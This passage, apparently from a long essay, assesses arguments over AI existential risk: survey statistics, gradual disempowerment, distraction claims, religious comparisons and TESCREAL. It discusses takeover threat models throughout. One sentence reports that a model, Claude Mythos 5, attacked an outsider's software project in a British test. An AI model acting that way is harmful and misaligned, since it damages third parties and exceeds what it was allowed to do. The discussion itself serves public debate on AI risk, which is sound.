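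Other critics think that fear leads to bad policy. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. These are real drawbacks of secrecy and licensing, as people on both sides can acknowledge. Whether they are worth accepting again depends on how large the danger is.

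### The charge of a corporate plot

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI models could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, and companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found these proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

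Alexander (2026) answered this kind of suspicion on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He distinguished three versions, in which companies exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their products are, to draw attention away from the harm AI already does, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms should be allowed to build it. He called all three clearly false, arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives said the same things before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

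His best evidence concerns Amodei. In a 62-page record from October 2013, Amodei discusses the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, at a time when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped competing organisations could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

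A man with no AI company to promote had nothing to gain from these warnings in 2013, so he is very unlikely to have invented them to benefit a firm founded in 2021. The record does not rule out self-interest now, because someone can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also find that this belief favours rules his own company can easily meet. Six weeks after Alexander wrote, Anthropic delayed its next model, which partly answers Legum, although the delay probably gained only a few days.

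Alexander also lists people who left companies, sometimes giving up millions of dollars, in order to speak out. Their departures show that some of the concern is sincere, but not that employees are as worried as outsiders, because the list includes only people who left to speak out. Financial motives can also lead people to play down the risk as well as exaggerate it. LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

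A more awkward criticism came from people who share the fear. Alexander opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), his name for roughly what Coxon did. He wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who had counted Alexander among his heroes since his teens, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate, since both conclude that the good side should hurry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the AI companies.

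This does not require anybody to lie. The reasoning is that of *The Plan to Singularity*, with a rival company in place of nanotechnology, and it has the same weakness. If every laboratory believes it is the careful one, all of them hurry, and the lead that was supposed to give them time for safety work never appears. Plan C works only for a company that is really ahead and is willing to use its lead for safety work when the time comes.

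### What the survey of researchers shows

Alexander took outsiders' views from a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

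Under this wording, a respondent who expects machines to run everything while people live on comfortably but without power could answer 10 per cent without expecting anyone to die. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and she suspects the share for extinction is low. Reporting the result as "over half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent risk of extinction" would therefore misquote the survey.

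AI Impacts also uses three versions of the question and assigns them at random. One asks whether future AI advances will cause such an outcome, another whether human inability to control AI will cause it, and a third whether AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in the 2023 survey the median answer was 5 per cent for the first version and 10 per cent for the version about loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 per cent for the first version, from 1,321 answers. The median for loss of control should not be the higher of the two, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could ruin humanity. People evidently find a disaster more likely when the question supplies a cause.

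*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, depending on the question. The "over half" in 2024 is therefore not necessarily a rise, since it may come from the version of the question that already had the highest share in 2023.

In 2023 about 20,000 researchers received invitations and 15 per cent took part. If 20,000 received them again in 2024, then 1,580 replies would be about 8 per cent. Low response is a problem if worried people are keener to answer. Suppose that 15 per cent respond and half of those give at least a 10 per cent chance. If everyone who stayed silent would have given less, the share among all researchers would be only

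$$0.15 \times 0.5 = 7.5\%.$$

That is the worst case, and AI Impacts has good reasons to think the truth is far from it. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and respondents were paid. In 2023, 95 per cent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10.3 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5 per cent, as the whole group. Researchers in industry and in universities both had medians of at least 5 per cent, which supports Alexander's claim about outsiders better than his list of resignations does.

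The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience, a clearly self-selected group, an adapted version of the question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. They had changed the wording slightly and were asking more than two years later, but the most likely reason for much of the gap is that these people had chosen to attend such an event.

The survey is good evidence of what AI researchers think but poor evidence of the danger, because they have been bad at predicting their own field and AI Impacts says plainly that their answers are inconsistent and unreliable. It does refute the claim that only cranks and salesmen worry. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though fear of extinction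 is only one of many possible reasons for that view.

### Slower catastrophes

Pinker and Alexander argued about a machine that turns on its makers, but other researchers expect a disaster that needs no such revolt. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does these jobs better, the institutions can keep running while responding less and less to what humans want. The danger comes from "complex interactions between multiple societal systems", each drifting away from human control (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

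If people's share of the decisions that matter fell by 5 per cent a year, it would halve in about thirteen and a half years, and no single year would look like a catastrophe. Every AI involved might do exactly what its owner asked. Neither solving alignment in MIRI's sense nor stopping one rogue machine would prevent this.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* existential risk. The decisive kind is the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky describes. In the accumulative kind, manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, lost trust and economic disruption each weaken society, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Ord's idea of a risk factor is similar. On the accumulative account, the harms AI does today are the early part of an existential catastrophe, so people who worry about either have a reason to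 work on both.

Neither account includes a date or a first critical try. This is reassuring because institutions have many chances to correct their course, but they also have no obvious moment to act. The accounts are harder to refute than *AI 2027* because almost any social trouble involving AI can be made to fit them. To make their account easier to test, Kulveit and colleagues would need to say which measurements should fall, such as the share of national income that goes to human workers, and by how much.

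### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Many critics reject the whole discussion of extinction because they think it draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The split became visible after the open letter of March 2023, when *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) warned of an emerging identity-based conflict between people concerned with existing harms and those concerned with future ones. In September 2026 Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that the public, offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption, is being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

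Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the psychological part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or stressed its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different dangers.

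The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned them much more than extinction did. The result is more convincing because worry about immediate harms started high and had plenty of room to fall.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of concern about AI. They did not test newspapers, parliaments or charities, which do have limited pages, hours and money. A minister who spends a month on a treaty about superintelligence has a month less for rules on automated hiring. Participants also read only a few headlines, once, long before the weeks when Coxon's warning was widely reported. To test Lennard's version of the claim, somebody would have to compare what legislators and editors did about present harms before and after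 September 2026.

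## Does likeness to religious prophecy count against the forecasts?

Some critics dismiss forecasts of AI catastrophe because they sound like religious prophecy. In both, a small group announces that the world is about to end, urges everyone to prepare, and expects either destruction or paradise. Thelot (2026) examines these likenesses in *The AI Apocalypse* and concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" than as an expression of ancient anxieties. Scholars of religion noticed the same likenesses years earlier, but the best-known of them did not draw that conclusion.

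### What scholars of religion found

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, makes the fullest comparison. His *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) observes that early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same hopes in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A later summary, *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019), adds a fourth element, a universe divided in two. Moravec and Kurzweil divide it into mind and body. In their account, people learn slowly and die because of their bodies, but computers will soon become far more intelligent than humans, and people will copy their minds into machines and live forever. They also hope to bring back the dead by simulating them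 accurately enough. They trust the evolution of technology to bring all this about, as the ancient writers trusted God.

James Hughes made his comparison as a transhumanist who had founded an institute with Nick Bostrom. His chapter appeared in the same 2008 volume as Yudkowsky's on the dangers of AI. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, counted the hope for a redeemer who will raise up the righteous as part of millenarian belief. He found such belief in Europe, India and China, and in fascism and revolutionary socialism. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, lists the four dangers Hughes warned about: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and "exclusive messianism", roughly the belief that one chosen group will save everybody. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial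 Imagination, 1626–2030*, recalled that he had classed Yudkowsky's institute as messianic. He called its "semi-monastic endeavor to build a literal deus ex machina" a form of magical thinking.

Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine as intelligent as a human, always seems to lie in the future. They note that groups predicting salvation have flourished in times of social stress, when a solution from outside is most welcome. Their answer to whether AI will save or destroy us is "Probably neither." Their point about the receding goal was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because AI's recent successes in research and mathematics are measurable partial progress, which people awaiting the Second Coming never had.

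None of these writers infers that a forecast is false because it sounds religious. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) thinks the religious ideas matter "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions", because popular books influence which research governments and companies fund. Hughes wanted to separate sound estimates of danger from the cultural assumptions attached to them, and warned that those assumptions can make people underestimate a risk as well as exaggerate it.

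### Where the rationalist story fits

Geraci's account fits the Yudkowsky of 2000 fairly well, since he hoped for uploaded minds and rescue by a superior intelligence. It fits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* much less well, because in that book's forecast everyone dies, including those who believed the warning, and nobody is resurrected. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) draws the same distinction between modern fears of technology and older Christian movements, which expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia. Crockford's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021) does count forecasts of extinction as millenarian, but only by using the term more loosely, for any sudden change that perfects or destroys humanity. That definition covers every warning of sudden extinction, whether or not it is true.

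Believers in the Singularity have their own list of ways it differs from the Rapture, the moment when many evangelical Protestants expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Hughes found the list in a Wikipedia article comparing the two. Several, but not all, of the claimed differences hold for the rationalists.

| Claimed difference from the Rapture | How well it holds for the rationalists |
|---|---|
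| People cause the event and can change its outcome | Well: MIRI has drafted a treaty to prevent it |
| The outcome is uncertain | For most of them, though Soares puts extinction above 95 per cent |
| Insiders have no privilege | Well: extinction spares nobody, and in 2000 Yudkowsky asked Singularitarians to share humanity's fate |
| No revenge on non-believers | Mostly: Roko's basilisk was close to it, but few accepted the argument |
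| No religious trappings | Poorly, since the first Secular Solstice in 2011 |
| Belief follows evidence | Partly: researchers can now test some steps of the argument |

Rationalists also point out that they revise their forecasts. The followers of William Miller did too, settling on October 1844 after an earlier date for Christ's return had passed. Revision counts in a forecaster's favor only if it responds to evidence that could have supported the opposite change. The AI Futures Project meets this condition, having moved its dates both earlier and later.

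Yudkowsky's record is more mixed. He did change his mind when he came to see AI as a threat, but as Clara Collier pointed out, he later kept that conclusion while replacing his reasons for it. Palladium describes something similar in the fear of nuclear war, where nuclear winter replaced worldwide fallout, and in the fear of industry, where global warming replaced pollution. This is a warning sign, because a belief that comes from temperament can outlive any particular argument for it. But so can a true belief, as when Alfred Wegener was right that the continents move but wrong about what moves them.

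### How much likeness should change a probability

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a warning of AI catastrophe is true, and then notices that it sounds apocalyptic. Let $a$ be the share of true warnings that would sound that way and $b$ the share of false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9b}.$$

If 80 per cent of true warnings and 90 per cent of false ones would sound apocalyptic, the probability falls only from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. If just 30 per cent of true warnings would, and the figure for false ones is still 90 per cent, it falls to 3.6 per cent. If true and false warnings are equally likely to sound apocalyptic, it stays at 10 per cent, even if every past false prophecy sounded like Yudkowsky's warnings.

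Critics usually offer evidence only about $b$. Thelot, for example, cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse. The list shows how false warnings sound, but the argument also depends on how a true one would sound. A true warning of extinction would have to describe the end of the human world. It would call for drastic action and would probably come from a minority at first. So $a$ must be high for those features.

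A correct forecast can match parts of Thelot's own template, which has six stages: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot's secular example of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Astronomers who had found a real asteroid on course for Earth, and who wanted money for a mission to deflect it, would be right about the threat and still match several of the stages.

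If $b$ is 90 per cent, $a$ would have to be about 8 per cent to bring 10 per cent down to 1 per cent in this way. More than nine in ten true warnings of extinction would then have to sound unlike an apocalypse, which is hard to imagine.

Some likenesses are more informative because a true warning could easily lack them. An asteroid warning need not promise the survivors a paradise, or come from a small group whose members happen to be the only people who can help. *The Plan to Singularity* had both features, and a reader in 2000 could reasonably have trusted it less because of them. The present forecast of extinction has neither, at least in MIRI's version. A critic should not treat the two features as independent evidence, because groups that expect a paradise often expect a saviour too. Once the first feature has lowered the critic's trust in a forecast, the second should lower it only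 a little more.

### The record of failed doomsdays

Predictions of the end have a terrible record, which is a better objection to the forecasts than their likeness to prophecy. Palladium traces the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War. In a parliamentary debate of 1932, Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, made a similar prediction. By Palladium's estimate, the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Later generations feared atomic explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, mass starvation in the 1970s, the exhaustion of metals and fuels, poisonous pollution and a planet too hot to live on.

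A simple rule shows how much such a record might count. If $n$ warnings have all proved false, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a chance of

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

of being true. With the 200 predictions on Thelot's list, that is about 0.5 per cent. With the eight technological dooms that Palladium describes, it is 10 per cent. But three of the eight require a nuclear war, which hasn't happened, and global warming is still under way. The remaining four give 17 per cent. The rule is crude, because it begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. Even so, the answer changes more than thirtyfold depending on which failures belong on the list, and a medieval preacher's reading of Revelation seems a poor guide to what happens when companies train AI.

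Palladium doesn't rely on a count either. It accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, and it rejects the nuclear scenarios mostly on physical grounds. For instance, weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than nuclear winter models predicted.

Some warnings also failed to come true because people heeded them. That does not make a warning false if it described what would happen unless people acted. Palladium credits industry with solving pollution, but adds that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. Crockford mentions the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Very few problems occurred, but programmers had by then spent years repairing old software. Nobody knows how much would have gone wrong without the repairs, so such warnings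 are hard to judge.

Predictions of extinction are also hard to judge by their record, because nobody can look back on a correct one. Anyone who checks will find only failures, however dangerous the world has been. An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests that the record still has some value. Fifty expert marksmen all fire at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Long survival is likewise some evidence that the dangers people have already faced were not enormous. It provides little evidence about the danger from superintelligence, which nobody has faced yet.

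This difficulty applies only to predictions of extinction. If famine had brought down civilisation in the 1970s, as Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* led readers to expect, plenty of survivors could have confirmed it. The record is therefore fair evidence that people who predict collapse tend to be overconfident, and Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology fits the pattern. This is only limited reassurance, because a mistaken forecast of collapse can still be right about severe harm. Baldwin wrongly expected bombing to end civilisation, but he correctly predicted that bombers would devastate cities.

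### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, attributes Yudkowsky's forecast to his fear of death. Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004 at 19, and Yudkowsky wrote a eulogy in which he refused all comfort. Watkins thinks Yudkowsky has been writing "about and against death" ever since. But Watkins also says he cannot tell readers whether AI will kill everyone, so his explanation, even if it is right, does not make the forecast more or less likely to be true.

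A motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight. If an electrician who sells rewiring says a house's wiring is dangerous, the owner may want a second opinion, but a scorched socket is evidence no matter who points it out. Similarly, Yudkowsky's grief might be a reason to discount his confidence, but it has no bearing on whether Claude Mythos 5 attacked an outsider's software project in a British test.

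The explanation doesn't fit very well in any case. Yudkowsky began describing AI as a threat in 2001, three years before his brother died. A person desperate to escape death also has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon, in case it can cure ageing. Fear of death would therefore explain Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for superintelligence better than his present wish to stop anyone from building it.

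Religious culture may explain why the story spreads, but not whether it is true. Hughes cites a 2010 poll in which 41 per cent of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports a more recent study, which found that beliefs about the end of the world influence how people respond to dangers such as climate change and AI. Someone who already expects the world to end will find a new version of the story easy to follow. Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that other religions prepare people differently. Shinto priests often performed rituals when Japanese factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. If Christian ideas make AI frightening, a survey should find that researchers who grew up in Japan are less afraid of it than Americans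 who know the same facts.

The comparison with religion may be more useful for predicting how believers behave. In 2012 Hughes was puzzled that people who expected AI to destroy humanity had done so little about it beyond small donations. He suggested this was because few had grown up with guns and they rarely lived near like-minded people with whom they could plan direct action. The Zizians later lived together, and some had guns, although the apparent motives for the killings had little to do with AI. Hughes expected violence to come mainly from the movement's enemies. He described a manifesto by anarchist groups that feared mind control and grey goo. It named the Singularity Institute among dozens of targets, even though the institute was once meant to outrace nanotechnology.

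Forecasters can also use Hughes's four dangers as a checklist. Yudkowsky's hope in 1999 that a self-improving AI would have a conscience fits the description of utopian optimism. Being 99.5 per cent confident of extinction, which the evidence cannot support, fits that of apocalyptic pessimism. MIRI has become less messianic since it stopped trying to build an AI that would save humanity and began asking governments for a treaty. AI companies have taken over the messianic role, each seeing itself as the careful one.

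### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have extended the charge of being religious to most of Silicon Valley. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists both look forward to settling space and creating minds very different from human ones. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres, a former longtermist, has called the bundle "a new, secular religion, in which 'heaven' is something we create ourselves".

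In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres distinguishes the belief that digital minds will replace biological ones whether people like it or not from the belief that they *should*. Torres considers ideologies that encourage this replacement as serious a threat as nuclear war. Torres quotes Google co-founder Larry Page, who regards digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Torres also discusses Yudkowsky, who said in an interview that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about one another and had fun, though he added that people do not now face this choice.

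These quotations matter for deciding whom to trust with the future, and a reader who wants human beings to continue may reasonably object to Yudkowsky's long-term hopes. But he warns that the kind of AI companies would actually build will kill everyone and leave nothing worth having, and his willingness to make a hypothetical trade is not evidence against this warning.

In the best-known reply from inside the movement, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan concedes that the label can help outsiders see what opponents share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths, yet both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that human minds are nothing special. Brennan compares this to how a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan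 objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. As for religion, Brennan notes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years worry most about AI, and people who don't may worry more about the climate, so the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". Brennan is right that philosophy doesn't settle whether the danger exists, but it does affect what to do about it. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban on advanced AI could itself be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity from ever becoming posthuman. Torres would like to slow or stop technological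 innovation in general, and so would see the same ban as a success. Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. The acronym therefore obscures that Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on the most urgent policy question.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor and early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, is unusual because he means his religious language literally. In 2012 Hughes called him the institute's principal backer and a conservative Christian. Thiel has since given lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power over the world before Christ returns. In them he presents calls to restrain AI as an end-times danger in their own right. Watkins quotes him as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". Thiel worries that people frightened of a technological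 catastrophe will accept a world government that promises to keep them safe.

Earlier Christian writers had seen the technology itself as the danger. Hughes described a retired minister, Tom Horn, who taught that Satan would use human enhancement to create hybrids of demons and people. In Thelot's comparison of the AI story with Revelation, the Antichrist is the superintelligence, which deceives people by seeming kind, whereas Thiel casts those who would stop the superintelligence as the Antichrist. The same prophecy can therefore be used to argue for or against regulating AI, and anyone who rejects warnings about AI for sounding religious should be at least as suspicious of Thiel's warning about regulation.

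His fear also has a secular version that deserves an answer. Bostrom counts permanent worldwide totalitarianism as an existential catastrophe. Palladium observes that calls for world government have accompanied every such fear of catastrophe, and Attlee wanted to put civil aviation under international control as early as 1932. MIRI's draft treaty is more limited because member countries would keep their own governments.

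If permanent tyranny and extinction are equally bad, a treaty that lowers the risk of extinction from AI by five percentage points is worth having unless it raises the risk of permanent tyranny by more than five. Inspectors have checked nuclear sites around the world for more than half a century, and this has not led to a world government. Inspectors who monitored computers would intrude much further into ordinary business, so the precedent is only partly reassuring. Thiel's argument would be stronger if he explained how inspecting datacentres would lead to permanent tyranny.
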